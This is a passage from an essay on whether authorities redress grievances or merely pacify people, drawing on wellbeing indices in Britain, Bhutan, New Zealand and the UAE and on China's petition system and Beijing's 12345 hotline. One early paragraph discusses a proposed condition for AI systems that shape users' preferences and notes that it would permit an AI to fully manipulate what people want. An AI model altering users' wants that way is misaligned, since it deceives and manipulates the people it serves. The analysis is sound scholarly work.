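An auditor could require that the residents' situation has improved (material change), that they would still accept it if they knew the facts (endorsement after full information), or that they would accept how they came to feel as they do (endorsement of the process). These standards give different results for the 1,000 households.

**Material change.** The pipes are as bad as before, so all 1,000 households are still without redress. This is the easiest standard to check and the hardest to evade with words, but the auditor has to measure the right thing. Sen compares two poor people, one of whom buys and eats more food than the other but is more undernourished because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. Similarly, a new pipe is not enough for redress if the household still can't drink the water.

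**Endorsement after full information.** Suppose the auditor publishes the cost of repairs, the hours of supply in other districts and the engineers' finding that the ground is sound. Of the 900 contented households, 700 now want the repairs. Together with the 100 that were never content, that makes 800 households with a grievance by their own informed judgment.

It is hard to decide what counts as full information. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a rational desire is one that would survive careful, repeated reflection on the facts, free from anyone's authority and from evaluative language. Nussbaum replies that his account covertly relies on his own values. Brandt gives the example of a rich man who grew up poor and still eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes. He considers the man's urge to save exaggerated, but that judgment requires some idea of how much saving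 is reasonable. Nussbaum also says that the women in Andhra Pradesh had to learn both that their situation was bad and that they were citizens with a right to a better one. An engineer's report can provide evidence that their situation was bad, but it can't establish that they had a right to something better.

The auditor must also decide when to ask. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a condition of this kind for AI systems that influence what their users want:

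D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened between the person and the system, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, D is how dissatisfied the person is with τ when judging it by θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed. On its own, this condition would allow pacification that fully succeeded, because people whose wants had changed completely would look back without regret. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, including one on manipulation.

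**Endorsement of the process.** The auditor now shows residents an internal memo in which officials planned the campaign to reduce complaints. All but 50 households object to being treated this way, and the objectors include 150 households that still think two hours of water is enough. Those 150 have a complaint about deceit, which new pipes would not remedy. The standard follows Colburn in looking for influences that work only while hidden. It is hard to apply to ordinary upbringing, because everyone acquires some attitudes before they can approve of the process.

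*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) combines several of these ideas, contrasting a preference that an AI system has induced with a commitment that is informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. An auditor learns more by applying these standards separately, because different versions of the story meet different ones.

| What happened | Material change | Full information | Process |
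|---|---|---|---|
| The city lied about the ground and left the pipes alone | Fails | Fails for most households | Fails |
| Residents saw the costs and chose a clinic over pipes in open meetings | Fails for water | Passes | Passes |
| The city repaired the pipes and secretly paid neighbours to praise the mayor | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The city did nothing, and residents who have always had two hours still call it enough after hearing the facts | Fails | Passes | Unclear |

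In the clinic case, the material standard is too narrow if the auditor checks only the taps, because the residents knowingly gave up one benefit for another and the clinic may count as compensation. In the case where the city paid neighbours to praise the mayor, it redressed the grievance about water but also manipulated people, so the auditor should report both.

The standards do conflict in the last case. Nussbaum would say that lacking something as basic as safe water matters whether or not anyone minds. On the satisfaction view, the city owes these residents only relief from any suffering they feel. The city could give a few streets a full supply for a year and then ask the residents again. The women in Andhra Pradesh, having tried both, would not choose to go back. Their preference is good evidence but not proof, because people tend to value a thing more once they have it, as the legal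 theorist Cass Sunstein argues in work that Nussbaum discusses.

An offer like this respects the residents more than either ignoring their answer or accepting it as final, because they can still turn the supply down. Even a firm refusal would settle the matter only for the adults who gave it, since their children drink the same water and nobody has asked them.

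## Happiness and wellbeing as official targets

Some governments measure how well people's lives are going, as well as what they complain about. They usually ask, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", and people answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Britain's Office for National Statistics has asked this in large surveys since 2011, along with questions about how happy and how anxious people felt the day before and whether the things they do are worthwhile.

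### How officials build a wellbeing figure

To compare policies, economists convert life satisfaction into wellbeing-years. One wellbeing-year is a rise of one point on the 0–10 scale, for one person, for one year. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, add up a policy's effects as

ΔS = Σᵢ Σₜ (1 − δ)ᵗ ΔWᵢₜ

Here ΔWᵢₜ is the change in person i's satisfaction in year t, and δ is a discount for the uncertainty of the future, which the British government sets at 1.5 per cent a year.

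British officials may then convert the total into money. They value a wellbeing-year at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, according to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* explains that the low figure comes from the value the government already placed on a year of healthy life, and the high one from research on what people would pay to be more satisfied.

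Suppose that the hypothetical city's campaign praising residents for their thrift raises the satisfaction of 2,000 adults by a quarter of a point for two years. Leaving out the discount, that gives

2,000 × 0.25 × 2 = 1,000 wellbeing-years

or £13 million at the central value. New pipes that raised satisfaction by the same amount for the same time would be worth exactly as much, so an appraisal that looked only at life satisfaction would favour whichever was cheaper. Officials are supposed to have reasonably robust evidence that a policy caused the change, according to OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*, but the campaign could pass that test.

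Bhutan's Gross National Happiness index relies much less on how people feel. It combines 33 indicators from nine domains, including health, education, living standards, culture and good governance. Each indicator has a sufficiency cut-off, such as six years of schooling or an income of 1.5 times the poverty line (Alkire 2022). According to the World Happiness Report, the survey also asks people how happy they are, but the index does not use their answers.

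Anyone who has enough in at least 66 per cent of the weighted indicators counts as happy and adds 1 to the total. Everyone else adds the weighted share of indicators in which they have enough, and the index is the average across all people. An official who wanted to raise the index would therefore gain most by helping people just below 66 per cent. Lifting someone from 64 to 67 per cent adds 0.36 to the total, compared with 0.03 for lifting someone from 30 to 33 per cent.

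OPHI (2023) reports that the index rose from 0.743 in 2010 to 0.756 in 2015 and 0.781 in 2022. According to the national broadcaster, BBS (2023), housing, income and schooling improved between 2015 and 2022, but people had fewer healthy days and took less part in politics. People with grievances about health care or political rights could learn nothing about them from the overall figure.

### What governments have done with the figures

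Bhutan has gone furthest in making happiness an official target. Its constitution obliges the state to promote the conditions for Gross National Happiness, and the government uses the index to plan, allocate resources and screen policies, according to SDG16+'s *Bhutan's Gross National Happiness framework implements a holistic approach to progress*. These uses give the results some weight, but the survey behind the index takes place every five to seven years, which makes it a poor tool for rewarding or punishing individual officials.

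The British government monitors wellbeing and considers it when appraising projects. In 2018 the Green Book, the Treasury's appraisal manual, named wellbeing as the aim of appraisal (Maclennan, *Treasury Green Book and wellbeing*, 2018). Guidance on wellbeing-years followed in 2021. The research centre that published Maclennan's article closed in 2024, but in June 2026 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament that the latest Green Book reaffirmed the importance of considering wellbeing (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). The manual does not set the government's objectives (HM Treasury, *The Green Book (2026)*). Officials may count wellbeing-years when comparing a bus route with a clinic, but ministers face no automatic penalty if national average wellbeing falls.

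New Zealand presented its first "wellbeing budget" in 2019. A law passed in 2020 required the finance minister to state wellbeing objectives, according to the New Zealand Government's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) on repealing this requirement. A later government complied by relabelling its general programme. Its *Budget 2025* lists a stronger economy, better public services and disciplined spending, and says that these "are also the Government's wellbeing objectives". The New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* removed the requirement when it took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line*.

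The Act also ended the Treasury's duty to report on wellbeing. In the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026), Finance Minister Nicola Willis argued that a strong economy and better public services already advance wellbeing. NZCCSS (2025), a council of Christian social services, had asked Parliament to keep both duties. The duties had made ministers talk about wellbeing but never bound a government to a target, because it could choose its own objectives.

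The United Arab Emirates came closer to making happiness a target with its happiness meters. In 2014 Dubai gave 14 government bodies an application for measuring happiness through websites, tablets and phones, according to IBTimes UK's *UAE names female cabinet member as minister of happiness*. Customers typically chose a happy, neutral or sad face after using a service. Their choices rate the service more than their lives, but they give each office a score that a superior can compare with other offices' scores.

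The UAE appointed a minister of state for happiness in 2016 and moved the portfolio to the Ministry of Community Development in 2020, according to its government. Its place in the international happiness ranking did not rise overall between 2015, when it was 20th (Chew, 2016), and 2025, when it was 21st. Semafor's *Dubai marks 10 years of minister of state for happiness* (2026) nevertheless suggested that the UAE might have been "on to something", since it had climbed to 21st.

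### The case for a single aim

Richard Layard, a British economist, has long argued that governments should aim to raise wellbeing above all else. Ministers have to choose between conflicting goals, and Layard and De Neve think they can do so coherently only if one goal takes priority. National income is a poor candidate because it counts a rich person's extra dollar the same as a poor person's and omits whatever money can't buy. Measures of life satisfaction give everyone equal weight and are based on people's own judgment. Layard and De Neve also suggest looking for new policies first in the areas that cause the most misery.

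Layard and De Neve would judge a society by its people's happiness, whatever had produced it, so a campaign that made residents content with two hours of water would pass their test. They could answer that freedom matters greatly to wellbeing, which they say would restrain any government that pursued wellbeing. But that restraint protects people mainly against interference they notice.

Layard and De Neve address the worry that people get used to hardship, so that a government guided by satisfaction would do too little about it. They reply that rich people also get used to good fortune, so redistribution lowers their satisfaction less than one might expect, and the case for it stands. This is a fair answer about moving money from rich to poor. It is less convincing for a district that has got used to bad pipes and competes for money with people who have chronic pain or intolerable noise.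 Layard and De Neve would give those problems high priority because people rarely adapt to them.

### Frey and Stutzer's objection

The economists Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, accept that surveys can measure happiness reasonably well. People who report being happy smile more in company, for example, and their friends also rate them as happy. They object to maximizing it because politicians have other aims. In their model, a government cares about the population's happiness, its own private benefits and its ideology, and it needs enough votes to stay in power. It pursues its own mix of these aims when re-election looks safe, and votes when it doesn't. Pursuing votes can differ from pursuing happiness because voters don't hold the government responsible for everything that affects them.

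A government judged on a happiness index has a reason to manipulate it. Frey and Stutzer point to governments that lowered the unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed, and to European countries that used accounting tricks to meet the deficit and debt limits for joining the monetary union. A government that can't distort one measure of happiness can also switch to a more flattering one.

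In *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, Frey and Gallus (2013) conclude that a well-being index can no longer be trusted once it becomes a policy goal. They think it is easier to manipulate than economic statistics because nobody can check an answer about satisfaction against an observable fact. Citizens may distort it too. A left-wing voter might report being less happy than she is to show disapproval of a right-wing government, and she would lose nothing by doing so.

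Documented cases of governments manipulating a national happiness index are hard to find. The actual cases in both papers concern economic statistics, and the methods Frey and Gallus describe for rigging a happiness survey are hypothetical. This is only mildly reassuring, because few governments have attached serious rewards or penalties to such an index, so the prediction of manipulation remains largely untested. New Zealand's relabelling resembles the switch to a more flattering measure, but the government did it openly and altered no data.

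Layard and De Neve challenge critics to name a better criterion than wellbeing, but the objections they answer don't include manipulation. National income is open to manipulation too, as Frey and Gallus admit. Outside measurement offers some protection, and Frey (2021), in *Governments Manipulate Data*, calls for statistical offices independent of the government.

Frey and Stutzer would still keep happiness indicators, preferably several, to inform public debate. They also hope that publishing regional figures will make politicians compete. That seems to conflict with their warning, since a mayor competing on happiness would have the same motive as a national government to manipulate the figures. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, adds that evidence is less open to manipulation when it has to withstand political debate before it affects a decision.

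Even an honest happiness index could mislead. *Self-reported wellbeing indicators are a valuable complement to traditional economic indicators* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey of 561 students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospital training posts they wanted. The researchers calculated how much of one feature, such as prestige, the students would give up for another. The students cared about things that a happiness question missed, so the trade-offs calculated from the happiness they expected in each post typically differed by 60 per cent or more from those calculated from their actual rankings.

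### How the figure can move when lives don't

A government that targets reported satisfaction can sometimes wait for people to adapt to a loss instead of remedying it. Frey and Stutzer cite research in which people's satisfaction fell when they acquired a moderate disability and almost fully recovered within two years, though recovery from a severe disability was incomplete. A minister who cut support for disabled people might therefore see their reported satisfaction fall and then rise without restoring the support.

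Part of such a recovery may come from changes in how people use the scale. Someone who gave her life a 7 before an accident may give it a 7 again because her idea of a 7 has changed. Benjamin and colleagues cite evidence that this happens. They also point out that people who already answer near 10 have little room to report an improvement. Others use only a few numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10, so a modest improvement may not show up.

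In five representative survey experiments, Husser and Fernandez found that small changes to the wording of a common happiness question altered the answers. The order of questions can matter even more. When researchers asked students how happy they were and then how many dates they had had in the past month, the correlation between their answers was about zero. When they asked about dates first, it was 0.66, according to a passage by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues quoted in Bet On It's *Grist for Arnold's Mill*.

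The blog Replication Index objects that experiments like this create an artificial situation and can't show how people answer ordinary surveys. That is a reasonable defence of ordinary surveys, but a government trying to raise its score could create the artificial situation on purpose. It would want to begin with something most people liked, since a correlation alone doesn't show whether the average would rise or fall.

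Frey and Gallus assume that chance influences such as the weather cancel out across many respondents. These influences should cancel out if interviews are spread throughout the year, but not if they all take place in the week after a festival or a pension increase.

A government could also skew the results through its choice of respondents. Frey and Gallus imagine one that leaves out prisoners, includes tourists, and sends interviewers back to non-respondents in prosperous areas but not in areas of high unemployment. Such selective follow-up could matter a lot because, as Benjamin and colleagues note, some widely used surveys get replies from only about half the people they approach, or fewer.

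People may also be afraid to answer frankly. A worker whose visa depends on an employer has little to gain from telling an official that he is miserable, even if the survey is anonymous, because he can't verify that it is. When the UAE created its happiness ministry, a Human Rights Watch researcher called the idea "sort of Orwellian and sinister given that this is a surveillance state", Chew reported, though the remark isn't evidence that Emiratis or foreign workers inflate their answers.

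### The people Bhutan no longer counts

Bhutan declared Gross National Happiness its goal in the 1970s. In the late 1980s its government began imposing northern dress and Driglam Namzha, the official code of etiquette, on the Nepali-speaking minority in the south. It also reclassified many of them as illegal immigrants, often because they could not prove they had lived in the country in 1958. By the mid-1990s about 100,000 people, roughly a sixth of the population, were in refugee camps in Nepal. Many refugees said that officials had expelled them or forced them to sign statements that they were leaving willingly. The government maintained that most had been illegal immigrants or had left by choice.

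An average over current residents can't register a loss like this, and may even improve because of it. Take an invented country of 600,000 people in which 240,000 count as happy on Bhutan's method and the other 360,000 have enough in 55 per cent of the indicators on average. Its index is

(240,000 + 360,000 × 0.55) / 600,000 = 0.73

The government then expels 100,000 of the people who do not count as happy, who had enough in 45 per cent of the indicators on average. They take 45,000 out of the total, and the index becomes

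(438,000 − 45,000) / 500,000 = 0.786

The index has risen by more than Bhutan's did between 2010 and 2022, although nobody's life has improved. Bhutan's own figures contain no such jump, because the expulsions happened long before the 2010 survey. Nothing suggests that the government expelled people to improve a statistic.

The index also includes attachment to the Driglam Namzha code among its 33 indicators. Asia News Network (2023) reported that this indicator fell by 12.2 percentage points between 2015 and 2022. The index counts less attachment to the code as less wellbeing. A Nepali-speaking resident who stayed in Bhutan and resents the code could therefore score lower, and the government could raise his score by persuading him to value it.

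Most of the people who left lived for years in seven camps in eastern Nepal, where interviewers could have asked them the same questions.

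## Counting petitions and protests against officials in China

China's leaders attached serious penalties to petitions, which few governments have done with a happiness score. In the 2000s, a county official could lose a promotion, or even a job, if too many local people took their complaints to Beijing. Researchers have since documented how officials kept these petitioners out of the count.

The petition system is called *xinfang*, which means "letters and visits". Every level of government from the county to the capital has a petition office, which people can write to or visit if they believe officials have wronged them. The office often lacks the power to order a remedy, so it refers the complaint to another authority. A study from before 2005 found that authorities dealt with only 0.2 per cent of petitions, according to *Chinese Petitioning System Offers a Dysfunctional Alternative*,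 by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC).

People keep petitioning higher levels of government partly because it improves their chances of a response. *Petitioning Beijing* (Li, Liu and O'Brien 2012) reports that in Xi Chen's study of 644 cases, high-level petitioning was 14 times more likely to get a "procedurally effective response". Such a response does not necessarily redress the grievance, but it is more than most local offices gave.

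### Why the centre wants petitions, up to a point

China's national leaders, known as "the centre", need petitions because local officials have little reason to report their own misconduct. A farmer whose township has taken his land without proper compensation has good reason to report it. The 2022 regulations on petition work describe petitions as a way for the party and government to learn how people live, and for the public to supervise officials.

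China's leaders did not want angry crowds outside their offices. In *Managing Social Stability*, Juan Wang (2015) argues that Hu Jintao's administration (2002–2012) tried to keep petitions as a source of information without losing control. It passed rules protecting petitioners while pressing local officials to discourage petitioning. Wang used a town government's meeting memos from 2001 to 2007, its annual work reports and interviews with local officials. Wang concludes that township governments tried to contain discontent instead of resolving it, because their appraisals rewarded them for avoiding penalties in the short term. The memos come from a single town, but they record what officials discussed among themselves.

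The number of petitions can also rise without more grievances. Registrations at the national petition bureau rose by nearly 60 per cent in the summer of 2003, compared with a year earlier, and by another 58 per cent in 2004. Li and colleagues found no sign that injustice had suddenly got worse. They attribute the surge mainly to petitioners' hope of getting help, since Hu and his premier, Wen Jiabao, had presented themselves as friends of people left behind by economic reform. The government had also abolished a detention system that police could use to send petitioners home.

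Li and colleagues used official documents and interviews with 101 petitioners, most of them interviewed in Beijing in 2007 and 2008. People who had won redress would mostly have gone home by then, so the interviews probably understate how successful petitioning was. The interviews are better evidence of what officials did, because police officers and local officials described many of the same practices.

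### Rankings and the one-vote veto

At first the government treated the newcomers gently and even arranged free bus rides to the ministries. When petitioning brought no results, some began to scatter leaflets in Tiananmen Square, stop leaders' cars or climb lamp posts. Officials called this "non-normal petitioning". In September 2004 they opened a holding centre at Majialou, in suburban Beijing, where staff registered people the police had caught, then summoned officials from their home areas to collect them.

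Late that year a central committee began ranking the provinces every month by the number of non-normal petitions registered at Majialou. Provincial leaders feared that a poor ranking would hurt their chances of promotion, so they ranked their prefectures the same way, and the pressure passed down to the counties. The State Council's *Regulations on Letters and Visits* (2005) required petitioners to seek solutions in their home province. In 2006 central directives threatened local leaders with penalties ranging from smaller bonuses to dismissal and criminal prosecution.

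These measures were part of stability maintenance (*weiwen*), the party-state's system for preventing and containing unrest. According to CECC's *28 Central Government Bureaus Establish Joint Mechanism*, the centre wanted local governments to settle disputes themselves so that fewer people would need to come to Beijing. That aim was sensible, but the ranking counted the people who came rather than the disputes settled locally.

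Some places also made the petition target a "one-vote veto" in county leaders' appraisals, so missing it cancelled their other achievements. Suppose an appraisal is worth 100 points, 10 of them for keeping petitioners out of Beijing. Without a veto, a leader who earns 85 of the other 90 points will score 95 by meeting the petition target and 85 by missing it. With a veto, missing it reduces the score to 0, so the leader loses 95 points instead of 10. This gives the leader a reason to take staff away from schools and roads to watch a few petitioners.

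Li and colleagues found no evidence that any official had failed an appraisal over a single petitioner, but Dui Hua, a human rights foundation, reports that even one petitioner could seriously damage an official's career. In Hebei, a provincial committee did reprimand six county officials by name for not coming to report on the petitioners assigned to them.

### How a petition drops out of the count

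Petitioners had to get to Beijing before anyone there could register them. At politically sensitive times, such as the annual session of the national legislature, some local governments watched petitioners' homes 24 hours a day and had police check passengers at railway and bus stations. If a petitioner still reached Beijing, staff from the local government's liaison office there went looking for them.

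These "retrievers" sometimes posed as petitioners outside the national petition bureau, listened for accents from their own province and seized the people they recognised. They held many of these petitioners in "black jails", often in the basements of liaison offices. Petitioners told Human Rights Watch that other retrievers had offered them bribes, or had promised to help with their cases if they left quietly.

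A petitioner who reached the counter filled in a form, had a short interview and received a referral, usually to a local government office. Petition offices often sent the referral to the officials the petitioner had accused, and many of those officials retaliated.

Registered petitions did not always stay in the count. Local officials bribed staff at the bureau and at Majialou to delete entries before the computer system recorded them permanently. They also paid Beijing police to take detained petitioners straight to a liaison office, so that Majialou never registered them. Police officers said the payments were between 2,000 and 40,000 yuan per petitioner. Two county officials in Henan called deletion a last resort. They told township officials that it cost money, but that failing to do it caused "a political loss".

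In the earlier multiplication, interception lowers the share of people who speak up, and deletion lowers the share of complaints that are recorded. Either could be much cheaper than redress. A man from Jilin wanted his city to refund 20,000 yuan that his mother had paid for retirement insurance because of misleading advice. City officials admitted that his request was not unreasonable, but refused because tens of thousands of other retired workers might ask for the same. If 20,000 people had each claimed that amount, the refunds would have cost 400 million yuan. At the prices the police described, deleting his petition would have cost at most 40,000 yuan.

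Petitioners who persisted after being sent home risked confinement in "legal education schools", labour camps or mental hospitals, and some ended up in court. *Stability justice* (Feng and Zeng, 2022) compares petitioners with other defendants, using published judgments and interviews with judges and prosecutors. Petitioners accused of threatening social stability spent longer in detention before trial, received longer prison sentences and were less likely to get probation. The authorities were also more likely to detain petitioners just before politically sensitive periods, which the seriousness of the offences wouldn't explain, though it might explain the longer sentences.

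### Pressure through relatives and feelings

Officials who wanted to avoid force could ask a petitioner's family to apply pressure. *Relational Repression in China* (Deng and O'Brien, 2012) describes how officials find out which protesters have relatives on the public payroll, recruit those relatives into a work team and assign each of them a protester to win over. They then punish the relatives who fail. In Jiahe county, Hunan, the government suspended more than 160 public employees whose relatives would not cooperate with the demolition of their homes.

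In Gongyi, Henan, a carpet factory worker knelt and begged her grandmother to accept the demolition of her house, because otherwise the worker would lose her job. The grandmother signed in tears to protect her granddaughter's job, and an official file would have shown one more household that had agreed.

Deng and O'Brien's main case is Huashui, a town in Zhejiang where farmers in eight villages had complained for four years that a chemical park was ruining their crops and health. In March 2005 protesters put up a tent at the park's entrance. The county sent in a work team that reportedly made more than 4,000 home visits in under two weeks, but the camp grew. On 10 April more than 1,500 officials and security staff tried to clear it, and over 300 people were injured in the violence that followed. The protesters let officials remove the tents only in late May, several days after the county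 promised to close all 13 factories.

Deng interviewed 122 people about the protest, including its leaders, officials and ordinary villagers. Because the subject was sensitive, she found them through other interviewees, so they may not be typical. The researchers also obtained officials' work diaries and an internal daily report, which help to check what people remembered.

The work team failed largely because the organisers had recruited people without close relatives in government jobs. The severity of the harm also mattered, and people in the worst-affected villages were usually harder to dissuade than a snack seller who lived about five kilometres from the park and stopped going to the protest after one conversation with his brother, a retired official. Local officials regarded the closure of the park as a "complete defeat", although it removed the cause of the complaint.

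Petition staff may also try to calm people without involving their families. Rui Hou calls this "emotional repression" in *Maintaining Social Stability Without Solving Problems* (2019), an ethnography of a Beijing petition bureau. A distressed petitioner may badly need a sympathetic hearing, but it becomes pacification if staff use it to get the petitioner to go home while the problem continues.

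### Fewer petitions, more confrontations

The national bureau recorded its first decline in petitions in late 2006. Police and long-time petitioners estimated that the number of petitioners living in Beijing fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and the end of 2008. Deleted registrations could explain some of the decline in recorded petitions, but not the drop in petitioners living in Beijing, because people had actually left or stopped coming.

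Village surveys suggest that many people still had grievances. *Of Time, Leadership, and Governance*, by Hou, Liu and colleagues, used surveys of 120 villages in six provinces from 2000, 2005 and 2008. Interviewers asked 20 randomly chosen households in each village to recall every petition and every "mass incident", meaning an on-the-spot confrontation. Because villagers supplied the numbers, nobody could have lowered them by bribing a clerk in Beijing. Petitions fell sharply after 2005, but mass incidents almost tripled between 2005 and 2006.

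A ministry that looked only at petitions would have concluded that the countryside was getting calmer, even though confrontations rose sharply. Hou and colleagues think officials' efforts to stop petitioning provoked resistance. Memories are imperfect, and reforms to the agricultural tax may have removed some reasons to petition, but neither easily explains the size of the rise in confrontations.

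The same study compared township party secretaries who had come from county government with those who had risen locally. Townships under outsiders had more petitions, and outsiders were more likely to end them by coercion and less likely to settle cases left over from a predecessor. Hou and colleagues explain this by the outsiders' expectation that they would move on and leave the consequences to someone else.

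The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Local secretaries served an average of 3.41 years, only about seven months longer than outsiders, so their knowledge of the township and their ties to its people may have mattered just as much. Counties might also have sent outsiders to townships that were already troubled, though the researchers' interviews suggested this was not the usual practice.

### Paying for quiet

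Many local governments paid petitioners to stop. Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang's *The Power of Instability* (2013) draws on fieldwork among grassroots officials to describe how these officials negotiated payments with protesters in exchange for going home. Lee and Zhang call the wider system "bargained authoritarianism". Bargaining can compensate people for a loss, but it can also leave them with much less than they are owed in return for their silence.

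Paying petitioners to come home can encourage other people to petition. Suppose a trip to Beijing costs 1,000 yuan and villagers think one petitioner in ten receives 5,000 yuan for coming home. The expected payment is 500 yuan, so nobody would go just for the money. If the county starts paying half of them, the expected payment rises to 2,500 yuan, and the trip becomes worthwhile even for someone with an invented complaint. A county could avoid this by compensating everyone it had harmed under the same rule, whether or not they travelled.

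Officials told Li and colleagues about a former soldier who had injured his legs falling off a roof while spying on women in a shower. He claimed he had been on duty, and threatened to leave for Beijing whenever he needed money. Such cases made officials reluctant to pay anyone. Petitioners also distrusted officials. Many took an offer as an admission of guilt and asked for more. Officials sometimes withdrew offers that petitioners were ready to accept, or withheld promised money.

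People sometimes petition again because they have a new grievance, rather than out of greed. One man in Henan took compensation and signed an agreement to stop, then petitioned over how officials had mistreated him during his first attempt.

### Demands beyond a county's power

Local officials also had reasonable complaints. One party secretary in Hebei accepted the national bureau's estimate that 80 per cent of petitioners were reasonable, but said that the centre had given him no policy for the other 20 per cent, only a target with a veto. If a county had 100 petitioners and fully satisfied 80 of them, the other 20 could still make it fail the target by going to Beijing.

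Some reasonable demands were also impossible to meet. A man from Hunan accused authorities in another province, Henan, of a business fraud that had bankrupted him. Under the rules, he had to register as a Hunan petitioner, although officials in Hunan had no power over Henan. In other cases, the events had happened decades earlier and the evidence was gone. Another petitioner wanted compensation, which a county might have been able to provide, but he said he would not stop until the government had also punished everyone who had denied him justice and ensured that officials could no longer harm innocent people.

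But officials often chose not to act when they could have. A county police chief in Guizhou told a farmer whose son had died after a beating in custody that he could not win, because more than 100 officials would have to lose their jobs. New leaders also gained little from exposing their predecessors' mistakes. In Hebei, after farmers petitioned about embezzled funds, a county party secretary made a village secretary they had accused read out his resignation to them, but this did not return the money.

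### What happened to the rankings after 2013

By mid-2012, party leaders had recognised that rigid stability maintenance would not work in the long term, according to Trevaskes and Nesossi's *Under Rule of Law* (2013). The national petition bureau stopped compiling its monthly ranking after a new leadership took over in March 2013, the South China Morning Post reported in *Controversial list of 'illegal' petitioners is halted*. That November, a deputy director of the bureau publicly confirmed that the central government would no longer rank local governments by petitions filed in Beijing, according to KSL. He also said the authorities would punish anyone who intercepted or detained petitioners, according to SHINE's *Reform for petition system to alleviate social tensions*.

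According to Seed Daily, an unnamed deputy head of a provincial petition office said the change had greatly reduced the pressure and lower-level governments had begun to concentrate on resolving cases. But other rankings survived. A May 2013 newspaper column, translated by Dui Hua, reported that the party secretary of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, had just proposed ranking counties and districts every month. Leaders of the two worst areas each month would face questioning, and leaders of an area that came top for three months in a row could be removed. Two areas would have ranked worst each month even if every area had improved.

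Petitions fell by a quarter from 2013 to 2016, according to official figures in the South China Morning Post's *Fewer Chinese citizens filing petitions against authorities*. The authorities published the percentage but not the number of cases. They had also encouraged people to use the courts and cracked down on rights lawyers. China Digital Times reported that a 2014 circular told petition offices to leave complaints about lawsuits to law enforcement bodies. A complaint that moves from a petition office to a court is no longer counted as a petition, even if the court provides no redress.

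Assessment of petition work has continued without the national ranking. Regulations that took effect in May 2022 forbid retaliation against petitioners and require an annual assessment of petition work. Superiors use this assessment as a reference when they evaluate officials (Yang 2022, *Handling of petitions, complaints standardized*). In 2025 the petition bureau in Meizhou, Guangdong, still listed regular assessment among its duties.

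Some of the pressure now falls on offices that avoid complaints. The petition bureau of Xinyang (2026), a city in Henan, reported that in 2025 it publicly criticized offices four times for shirking or delaying petitions and referred two cases for disciplinary action. Such penalties give officials a reason to handle petitions instead of hiding the people who bring them.

Governments also still try to keep petitioners away from major events. In a self-assessment for 2022, Beijing's municipal petition office listed special plans for persuading petitioners to return home during the Winter Olympics and the Communist Party congress. It reported meeting a "four non-occurrences" target for the Olympics. A target of zero resembles the one-vote veto because a single incident is enough to miss it. That year, Shenzhen's petition bureau listed bringing back residents who had bypassed local offices to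 petition higher authorities among its duties.

The petition office of Dongcheng, a district in central Beijing, called stability during major events its "primary political task" in its 2025 report on law-based government. It reported accepting 100 per cent of petitions promptly and completing 100 per cent on time. A year earlier, it had admitted accepting some petitions late, handling some inadequately and taking too little action against unlawful petitioning.

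These local documents show that completion targets and event-security targets outlasted the national ranking, but they don't establish whether superiors elsewhere still penalize a county for each petitioner who reaches Beijing. Dongcheng also reported resolving 41 difficult cases left over from earlier years. An auditor could start by visiting those petitioners to find out whether the district had provided redress.

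## Letting complainants grade the response in China

China's petition rankings gave officials a reason to keep complaints out of the record. Beijing's 12345 hotline, which the city reformed in January 2019, appears to remove that reason. The city's call centre records each complaint before a local office sees it, and later phones complainants to ask how the office handled it. A local leader's score depends on residents answering "yes" in those calls, so posting police at railway stations to intercept petitioners won't improve it.

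### How an office earns its score

Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer, in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing's digital citizen request system*, follow one complaint through the system. A man they call Mr Wang reported rubbish dumped at a factory gate. A hotline operator chose a category from a list of 2,245 and sent the case to the district, which passed it to the town. The town confirmed receipt within ten minutes, and the next day its staff inspected the site and had the rubbish cleared. In a recorded call about the outcome, Mr Wang said he was satisfied and, five seconds later, very satisfied. The recording went into the file as proof. Hotline staff then called him again with scripted questions.

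Officials have two hours to deal with the most urgent cases, 24 hours for problems with water, electricity, gas or heating, and seven days for most other requests. Cases that involve several departments get 15 days, or 30 if they are especially complex.

The call centre phones a random sample of complainants and asks three yes-or-no questions, according to Zhang, Zhai and Li (2023), in *Performance ranking, span of control, and grassroots government responsiveness*. Has the government responded to the complaint, has it resolved the issue, and is the caller satisfied with the response? The score is the average of the three percentages of "yes" answers:

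score = (response rate + resolution rate + satisfaction rate) / 3

A complaint counts as resolved if the caller says it was, and a caller may not know whether a repair will last. Averaging the rates also lets an office offset unsolved problems with satisfied callers. An office with rates of 100, 60 and 95 scores 85, and so does one with rates of 100, 80 and 75, although the first resolved 60% of its complaints and the second resolved 80%.

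Every month the city's party secretary names the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked of more than 330 streets and towns. Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues heard of one street party secretary who had to explain a low ranking to district officials six times in a week.

### Signs of better service

By December 2024 the resolution rate had risen from 53 to 97 per cent and the satisfaction rate from 65 to 97.3 per cent, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024). Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025) reports that the hotline handled 24.195 million contacts in 2024, 12.9 per cent more than in 2023.

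Some of the results are easier to check than a percentage. By March 2023 the hotline had led to 1,326 new lifts in old buildings and helped residents to get 367,000 charging points for electric bicycles and 122,800 property certificates, according to China Daily (2023). However, the city might have installed some of the lifts without the hotline.

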